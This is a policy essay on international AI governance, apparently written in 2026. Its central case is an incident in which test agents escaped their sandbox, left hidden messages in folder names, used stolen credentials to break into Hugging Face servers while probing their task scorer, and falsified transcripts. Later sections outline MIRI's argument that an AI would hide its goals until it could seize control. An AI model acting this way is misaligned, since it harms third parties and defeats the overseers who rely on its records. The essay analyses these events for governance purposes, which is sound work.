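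Governments can start building a shared picture of AI with periodic assessments, in which scientists review all the evidence on a subject, usually over several months. Governments can use these to write laws, hire inspectors or draft a playbook. An incident report covers a single event. A first version can arrive within hours, in time to warn others with the same weakness, although a full explanation may take months. Live monitoring provides constant measurements, which arrive within seconds or hours. In a takeoff lasting days, only live monitoring and the earliest incident reports would be fast enough to trigger a response.

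### What the scientific panels can see

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It was modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

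The first full edition came out in January 2025 and was already slightly out of date. The writers had stopped collecting evidence on 5 December. Two weeks later OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and abstract reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it. The writers then published two shorter updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards that November. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February 2026.

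These assessments can identify the right danger. When asked that month what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Five months later, agents broke into Hugging Face. But a government could not have used such a general warning to predict whose agents would cause trouble, or when.

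The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts from all regions, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel writes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, which can inform policy but may not prescribe it. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. This saves time compared with the climate panel, whose summaries governments review line by line before publication.

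The UN panel's mandate has two large gaps. It covers only non-military AI, so a takeoff that began in a defence laboratory would fall outside it. The General Assembly also asked the panel to analyse existing research and gave it no right to examine unreleased models or question the people who build them. In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the panel acknowledged that without independent testing, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill", The Stack reported. The panel also warned that evidence was struggling to keep pace with the technology, according to Le Poidevin of Reuters.

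Members also disagreed about what to cover. In a note that The Millennium Project (2026) published in May, Bengio wrote that most of them worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI systems, but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. Four months later, the panel's first thematic brief was about loss of control, apparently because the break-in had settled the disagreement in Bengio's favor.

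National AI safety institutes work more directly with AI models. Ten governments, including the European Union, formed an international network of these institutes in 2024. China is not a member. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release, including OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but only because the companies agreed. The network has mostly worked on common testing methods. For example, a joint exercise in 2025 compared ways of testing whether AI agents leak data or assist in fraud and cyberattacks. Shared methods let governments trust each other's results, but members have no general duty to share what a company shows them in confidence.

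Monitoring and emergency response are less developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), the outcome of a scientific meeting that May, lists ecosystem monitoring and incident response among the problems that still need research.

### Five days at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of these arrangements because the dates are known. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an AI agent tries to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It kept each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but let the agents download software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

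Some of the exercises may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed with one another during the incident.

On 8 July, agents found a way to make Artifactory pass their requests to the internet, and began leaving messages for each other in the names of its folders. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July, another uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials when they processed it. That afternoon, agents ran their first commands on those servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the company's dataset workers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

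Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). No human directed the individual steps. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

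The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI's staff to them. The next day the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack this way, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

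### What each account added, and when

The delays below run from 11 July, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | Account | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 10 days |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate investigations | 46 days |
| 21 September | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes its brief | 72 days |
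| 23 September | The Security Council meets on the risks of advanced AI | 74 days |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) established that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model had powered it. For five days, a government reading the disclosure could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. That suspicion could have been dangerous if the victim had been a Chinese ministry.

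In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were responsible and had been trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It promised a technical report but gave no date for it, as Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July.

In August, METR corrected the earlier account of the agents' motive. The agents had already worked out the flags by another method, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the effort gained the agents nothing. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For a government, this account is more worrying than the first, because investigators rely on transcripts to find out what agents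 did.

The UN brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, relied on the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It could still help, because officials in Nairobi or Beijing may find an account from forty experts from all regions easier to accept than one from OpenAI, an American company. The panel also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

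Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the panel's interpretation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the brief treated careless engineering as a mystery about the model and neglected the company's legal liability, and they objected to describing agents as having motives. They are right that people made several of the decisions that mattered, and the panel also said that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices. But liability would not explain why hundreds of agents, each with its own task, joined an attack that some of them had described in writing as outside their instructions. Governments need to know about both the company's mistakes and the agents' behavior, because better sandboxes and penalties for negligence would not necessarily fix the way developers train agents.

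The Security Council's members could read all of this by the time they met. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The meeting was a briefing that added few new facts, and the American and Chinese representatives took opposite positions on global governance.

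A delay of 72 days would take up about two-fifths of a six-month takeoff. Most of the delay was not the UN's doing. The panel published 26 days after the August investigations, which is quick for a committee of 40. METR's investigators entered OpenAI's offices eight days after the company's first statement, but they needed three visits and four weeks, with about 1,300 very long transcripts to read. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable.

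The longest delay came before anyone outside the companies knew. OpenAI's technical report shows that an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the alert of 19 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

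Even so, the Hugging Face case was fairly quick by the standards of 2026. Australians did not learn of June's intrusion into their country's health insurance statistics until 23 September, when the prime minister told them.

### The treaty that detects explosions before it is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that a slow institution can produce fast data. The treaty is still not in force, but its signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 and began building its monitoring system. About nine-tenths of the 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned around the world now operate. Separate groups of stations monitor vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low sounds in the air, and airborne radioactive material. A data centre in Vienna combines the measurements and sends them to member states.

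North Korea, which has never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear weapon on 12 February 2013. Member states received the system's first automatic estimate of the test's time, place and size a little over an hour later, before North Korea announced it. The Security Council condemned the test the same day and tightened sanctions 23 days later.

Proof that the explosion was nuclear took much longer. In April, 55 days after the test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected forms of xenon gas consistent with it. Such a late detection would have been too late for most uses in an emergency, but a signal like the first estimate would be enough to start a measure as limited as a two-day research freeze.

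Two features of the system would suit AI monitoring. The signatories built and paid for it without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The data centre also leaves member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, so its staff can send out data without first having to win a political argument. An AI monitoring centre could similarly report how much computing power each large company was using for training and research, and leave governments to decide what to do.

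But nuclear explosions are unusually easy to monitor. Their vibrations travel through the ground across borders, so other countries can detect a North Korean test without North Korea's consent or access to the test site. An intelligence explosion inside a data centre might look from outside like little more than a steady demand for electricity. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents only because they attacked it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI and improved its models, outsiders might not have noticed. Monitors would need instruments at the data centres, such as the power and network meters in the MIRI draft, placed where the AI systems being monitored can't alter the readings. They would also need the companies' records of what the chips were doing.

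Building the system was slow, too. The first stations were certified in 2000, and some are still missing. A network for AI could start with the few dozen largest data centres. That should take much less time than putting instruments on remote islands, but probably still a year or more. The data also did not stop North Korea from testing again, twice in 2016 and once in 2017.

### The COVID-19 alarm

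On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm then available to it under international health law. At that point, 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases and no deaths. The declaration gave all governments the same warning while case numbers outside China were still small.

Most governments did little in response to the WHO's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed events at the request of the WHO's member states, judged in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, and that the declaration did not lead to a forceful response in most countries. Many governments chose to wait and see, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month.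 Many acted in earnest only after 11 March, when the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect. By then there were more than 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The week lost before the declaration therefore did much less harm than the six weeks lost after it.

South Korea used the time better. It approved a commercial test for the virus on 4 February, under an emergency procedure it had created after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Its officials had much the same facts as their counterparts in Europe, but they also had this procedure and recent experience of facing an outbreak without it.

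The WHO's declaration did not oblige any government to test, trace or close anything. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June failed for a similar reason. The monitoring tool worked and the responders found the cause, but apparently nobody had told them in advance to treat a message board set up by the agents as a reason to stop the test.

The pandemic panel also wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak immediately, without the approval of the government concerned, and to send investigators at short notice. An AI body would need similar powers. METR agreed that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR said the company had removed nothing important without an explicit note in the text, but an international body would be in a weak position if it had to negotiate its first warning with the company it was warning about.

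### Facts that stay inside companies

The main model behind the break-in was an internal prototype OpenAI never intended to release. Pre-release testing, the main form of access national institutes have negotiated, would not have covered it. This is the central difficulty in a takeoff, because AI systems would be speeding up research inside the company, possibly for months before customers saw any of them.

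A company can also control how much outsiders learn about an internal model. METR's staff received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR praised OpenAI for this unusually good access. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded the signals in May, the later attack on OpenAI's cluster and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI also limited them to publishing thirty excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning.

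METR acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and said this concern affected some of its decisions during drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no reason to think it concealed anything serious, but investigators who depend on invitations will always be under this pressure. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the results. METR had by then documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

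Companies have legitimate secrets. A detailed report could help rivals move faster, which was Anthropic's worry when it redacted METR's evidence, and it could show criminals how to defeat a sandbox. Splitting the report could reduce these risks. Every government would get a short notice of what kind of system was involved, what it had reached and whether anyone had stopped it. The notice could report that a model was loose on someone else's servers without explaining how the model works. Only a small group of cleared specialists from several countries would see the logs.

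Companies can also lack facts about their own systems, as the eight weeks of missed signals show. No treaty can make a company report something its staff have not noticed or understood. Better monitoring should help. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products, which were not running during the tests, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The problem would be worse if AI systems learned to hide their abilities from their testers.

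### What companies would have to report

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that, at the Security Council meeting, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also asked for rapid systems to report and classify incidents, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for notification of those that matter to global security. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, went further and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

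Existing laws leave most of this out. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under the state's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require companies to routinely share lessons with other developers.

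GovAI recommends extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of serious cases and telling companies which data they must keep. It suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. That protection would ease METR's worry about discouraging disclosure, although a government might find it hard to explain to the victims of an attack.

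The rules for disease outbreaks offer a simple test for deciding which events to report. Health officials ask four questions about an unexpected event: whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Officials can apply this test before they know the cause, which often takes the longest to establish.

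An AI version might ask whether a system exceeded its permissions, reached another organisation's computers or concealed its actions, and whether other companies' models could do the same. By OpenAI's later account, the answer to two of these questions was yes on 26 May. Agents had reached the internet against the rules, and others had used strangers' credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A report that day would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks' warning, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected the two facts at the time. A reporting deadline that starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have helped, so companies also need a duty to look for such behaviour and report it to somebody with the authority to stop a test.

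A rule this broad would produce many unimportant reports. That is a problem because a takeoff would probably bring many incidents just when officials had the least time to read about them. AI can do some of the sorting. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff had to switch to a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers. An international reporting centre would need a suitable model tested and installed before an emergency.

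Compliance is the other weakness. Aviation has one of the oldest and best-developed international systems for learning from accidents, yet countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under its rules (Lampert, 2026, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*). Missing reports might be easier to notice in AI, because the leading developers are few and mostly in two countries. But those two countries also have the most to hide from each other. An AI reporting system should therefore take reports from victims as well as from developers and their home governments. In July 2026, for example, the world first heard about the OpenAI agents from Hugging Face, three days before OpenAI's own alarm.

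## Will governments build any of this before a crisis?

Governments would have to create such a reporting system themselves, and most of the other measures described so far are also only proposals. In his 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that governments are very unlikely to agree on anything meaningful before advanced AI arrives.

### Why Leicht expects prevention to fail

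Leicht argues that an international AI agreement would achieve little without the United States, which produces most frontier models and controls much of the chip supply. But the United States needs little from other countries on AI. American politicians could pass stricter rules at home if they wanted them, and they have no domestic standard that they want the rest of the world to adopt. They may want factories, military bases or intelligence from other governments, but they can bargain for those separately.

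China could not easily lead instead. Washington would be suspicious of any country that joined a Chinese process, and countries that rely on American chips and models would not want to risk losing them. An enforceable agreement would also require both powers to give outsiders some access to the weights and training methods they guard most closely. Leicht accepts that verification technology has improved, but doubts that two suspicious governments would trust it. Smaller powers have little leverage and know less about AI than the governments they would be trying to restrain. Their proposals can also look like attempts to catch up.

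He also thinks governments disagree too much about how important AI is. His main evidence is how they responded to the "diffusion framework", an American export rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best chips. India was in the second tier, and EU countries were split between the first and second. Leicht argues that governments which understood the value of those chips would have responded with threats, counter-offers and top-level meetings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the European Commission did object publicly and it was reasonable to wait. The Biden administration published the rule a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration cancelled it that May.

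Even if governments agreed today, Leicht expects their views to change faster than they could finish a treaty. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. Once AI became a matter of economic policy and electoral politics, ministers and heads of government took over from the technical advisers. They had little reason to trust compromises made by people with different priorities, and the Act almost failed. Treaty negotiators might face this problem several times, as the main concern shifts from deepfakes and jobs to military power. But the Act did pass in 2024, with rules for general-purpose models that the first draft had lacked. That is mildly encouraging, although treaty negotiators, unlike EU governments, usually can't outvote a reluctant member.

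Leicht still thinks preparation is worthwhile. He expects governments to agree on narrow measures after something has gone wrong, such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks or an arms race that has become too expensive. Before then, he wants more governments to understand AI, especially those that often host or mediate negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He also wants experts to have short, modular proposals ready for leaders to use at a crisis meeting. Without such preparation, he warns, leaders may repeat the mistakes of the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined their experts. His advice closely resembles the proposals for shared situational awareness and the Chatham House plan for ready-made drafts, so his objection applies mainly to preventive measures.

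A fast takeoff would also be a problem for his alternative. His models of reactive diplomacy are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The naval powers signed their treaty more than three years after the First World War ended, and the Iran negotiators took about twenty months to turn an interim agreement into a final one. A takeoff lasting months would probably leave leaders less time than that, and one lasting days would leave them almost none.

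### The barriers Chatham House lists

Wilkinson and colleagues list four barriers to agreement. Two largely match Leicht's: US-China rivalry and the weakness of international bodies whose members disagree about how much AI matters. Their Chatham House paper cites another of Leicht's essays, so the match is not independent confirmation.

The paper adds that companies have far more money and knowledge than the officials who regulate them. It cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years. The remaining barrier is the loss of shared facts. People in many democracies trust governments, scientists and the media less than they did twenty years ago, and governments that can't agree on what counts as evidence will struggle to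 agree that someone has broken a rule.

These additions affect even the work that Leicht considers feasible. Rivalry mainly blocks prevention, but a government without experts can't judge whether a playbook's trigger has occurred, and one that distrusts the source of a warning won't act on it. Governments could hire more experts within a year or two if they were willing to pay them, but rebuilding trust would take much longer.

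### What governments said in September 2026

By September 2026 governments were paying more attention to AI than when Leicht wrote. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. This suggests that most foreign ministries have noticed AI, but it is weak evidence that they agree about it, because a delegation that wanted cheaper access to AI counted the same as one that feared losing control of it.

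The Security Council's meeting on 23 September was more specific. France convened it and argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because the technology makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Yoshua Bengio told members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

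Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and safely run them, Xinhua reported. He also wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would not prevent a takeoff, but inspectors who had learned to verify it would have some of the skills needed to verify a limit on training.

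These requests are some evidence against the Chatham House view that companies will resist costly rules. But asking for rules is easy when the American government has already refused to negotiate them. A better test would be whether OpenAI and Anthropic would give foreign inspectors the right to stop a training run.

President Trump made the American refusal plain the day before the meeting, when he told the General Assembly that his government would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or new global structures. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

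China sounded more open. Its government does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Council, however, Ambassador Fu Cong mostly defended each country's freedom to choose its technology, criticised exclusive technology blocs and promoted open-source models. Open models, which no government can recall, would make a limit on training harder to enforce. It is also unclear whether China would admit inspectors to its data centres, and while the United States refuses to negotiate, China can support oversight in general terms without having to say.

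Other permanent members were divided too. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted one set of global safety standards and promised to make AI central to Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international talks should proceed by consensus, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

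Events in 2026 therefore fit Leicht's claim about incentives fairly well. Two days after the Council meeting, Washington and Beijing agreed on a bilateral channel for reporting incidents, which is the kind of narrow deal he expected. American policy has also changed quickly, as he would predict. The United States signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but under a new president it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement fifteen months later. This also gives supporters of prevention some hope, since a later president could change course again.

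### What the Global Dialogue has produced

The UN's main forum for these disagreements is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

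The meeting negotiated no obligations. Its two chairs summarized where views seemed to be converging, and UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out their summary. Delegates broadly agreed that AI could help development if countries build the capacity to use it, and that large gaps in computing power and skills persist. They also agreed on the need to protect human rights, especially children's, and to increase international cooperation. None of these points concerns loss of control, incident reporting or limits on training.

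*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found that even human rights divided the participants. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly mentioned human rights, but the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not. The scholars thought wider access to AI was the subject most likely to yield real commitments. They found very little in the statements about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security.

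After its first session, the Dialogue had contributed almost nothing specific to preparing for a takeoff. It would be unfair to call this a failure, because many of the governments in Geneva have no frontier developers and care more about access. The Dialogue also gives every state a seat, which may help other arrangements gain legitimacy later.

The consensus behind the Dialogue then weakened. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and a risk-management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At about the same time, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции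 по ИИ* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected.

The vote may exaggerate the opposition to the panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that the co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Some governments probably objected more to the sponsors than to the text. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Still, only fifteen months after creating both bodies without a vote, governments were divided over a text supporting them.

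### A calendar test

Suppose the politics changed and formal talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027. The table shows when the treaty would take effect if negotiators and legislatures moved as fast as they did for each of four arms-control treaties.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | In force | Same pace from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | Late 2028 |
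| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | Late 2029 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | Mid-2031 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 2044 |

None of the four would be in force by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, and only a treaty that moved at the Washington pace would have been signed by then. If a takeoff began in 2035, the end of the decade in which MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans, three of the four would be in force.

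The table makes treaties look faster than they are, because it leaves out those that never took effect, such as the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Its starting dates are also late. It counts the non-proliferation talks from the first American draft, but Ireland had raised the idea at the UN in 1958. No AI talks of this kind are due to start in January 2027. If they had to wait for the next American president, in January 2029, the treaty would not take effect until late 2030, even at the Washington pace.

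Some negotiations have moved much faster after long preparation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began discussing a nuclear test ban in October 1958 and made little progress for years. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, their negotiators met in Moscow and settled a text in ten days. The treaty was in force by October. They agreed quickly partly because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. An AI treaty that omitted its hardest inspections could also be negotiated quickly, but it would not cover a secret training run.

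Earlier agreements also save time. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took about 21 months from the first talks in 2009 to its entry into force, because both sides already had experience with inspections under an older treaty. AI has no older treaty to build on, but governments could start inspections sooner after a treaty takes effect by creating a preparatory commission as soon as they sign it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's preparatory commission had four years to train inspectors, who began work within weeks of the convention taking effect.

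### What governments can do without a broad treaty

Much of the useful work doesn't need a treaty with many members.

| Contribution | What needs a broad or binding agreement | What smaller groups could do sooner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention | A limit on training in both the United States and China | National laws requiring notice of large runs; conditions on chip sales |
| Playbooks | A promise that all leading developers will stop together | Drafts, exercises and matching emergency laws |
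| Prior authorisation | Permission to act against a state that resists | Agreements with countries that host data centres |
| Shared situational awareness | A right to enter companies and inspect military AI | Common incident forms, shared test methods, briefs by existing panels |

Existing bodies can do their own work quickly. The UN's scientific panel completed its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Its members could publish another brief, or propose a common form for describing incidents, without waiting for governments to ratify anything. But to access a company's unreleased models, they would need the company's consent or a national law.

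Creating even a modest new body is slower. Governments agreed on the Global Dialogue in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, but it did not meet until July 2026, about 21 months later, and then for two days of discussion. The naval treaty took about as long to enter into force after the Washington conference opened. So it makes sense to add tasks to existing bodies wherever possible.

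*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) goes further and proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would support common standards for tests and incident reports, help governments build expertise, and provide a place to share information about frontier risks. It would start with a coalition of willing states, including Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states, and build on the existing network of national AI institutes. It would eventually need the United States and China, but could start without them.

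Their plan partly answers Leicht, whose objections are strongest against agreements that need both the United States and China. A coalition could share incident reports, rehearse a shutdown and pass laws covering data centres on its own territory without American or Chinese consent, but it could not stop OpenAI from training a model in Texas. Many of its members also depend on American chips, a problem Leicht raises, so they would do better to present the coalition as a way of sharing warnings than as a campaign against American companies.

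The United States might join parts of this under another name. It already leads Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains. At the partnership's summit in June 2026, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). That position differs sharply from Belfield's proposal to sell chips only to countries with adequate safety rules. But Belfield's agreement would need chip-producing states to cooperate, and a later administration could use Pax Silica for this because it already brings some of them together.

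### How new institutions could do harm

A weak institution can be worse than none if governments believe it protects them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, but soon after signing began to expand a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western officials had suspicions but no reliable way to check them. An AI agreement without inspections could similarly help a government hide a secret project. To limit this danger, the body running the agreement should regularly state what it can't monitor.

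Limits can also restrain only the careful companies. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one and pauses for four months while the careless one carries on. Its lead shrinks to two months, which leaves it less time for safety work later, when its models are more dangerous. Governments could avoid this by delaying the limits until every leading developer's home country has joined, but that gives each country a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty has still not taken effect because of a condition of this kind. A better condition would cover only the few countries with companies close to the frontier, and would let the others resume work if one of them left.

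Even an agreement that everyone obeys can push a race into whatever it leaves out. The Washington treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it limited only the size of individual ships. The powers then built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not agree to cap their total cruiser tonnage until 1930, eight years after the treaty. A limit on training compute might similarly push developers towards improvements that need less of it, and eight years would be far too long to wait for a correction. The technical body would need authority to revise the limits within weeks, as in the MIRI draft, but without letting one country cancel the revision.

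The last drawback is that treaty work would take up the time of the few people who understand frontier AI well enough to advise a government. Bengio, for example, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. If experts like him spend 2027 on a treaty that nobody signs, they will have less time to test models or train the officials who would answer an incident call. Supporters of prevention can reply that the treaty drafts would still be useful. A definition of a dangerous training run, or a procedure for inspecting a data centre, could go into Leicht's drawer and save time after a crisis. The work would mainly take time from a few specialists, since most diplomats at the UN would not otherwise be testing models.

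Those specialists should therefore begin with work they can finish before the earliest forecast dates for a takeoff. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. By then a small group could have written a one-page incident form and tested it on the Hugging Face case, and governments that liked it could start using it the week of the meeting.

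## Does any of it matter if an AI takeover is sudden?

An incident form is useful only if something goes visibly wrong while people can still respond. An AI takeover might never give them that chance, and this is the most serious objection to the whole idea of preparing. The objection has four steps:

1. A capable AI system with the wrong goals will hide them from the people who could correct it.
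2. It will act against people only when it expects to win.
3. People will therefore get no warning that they can use.
4. So whatever governments prepare beforehand counts for almost nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, make the best-known case for the premises of this argument, though not for its conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* starts from the fact that developers want AI that can pursue a goal through all sorts of obstacles. If the system ends up with a goal nobody intended, anyone who tries to change that goal or switch the system off is another obstacle, even if the system doesn't fear or hate anybody.

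Testing may not reveal whether an AI would try to take over. MIRI thinks we can learn little from an AI's good behavior while it has no real chance of succeeding. A failed attempt would get it shut down, whereas by waiting it would gain more ability and access. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively".

After that, events could move very quickly. MIRI's low estimate is that a superintelligence would be like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, each doing about two hundred years of thinking a week. Experiments would still take time, as MIRI accepts, so new technology would not arrive ten thousand times sooner, but no international body could keep up with such an opponent.

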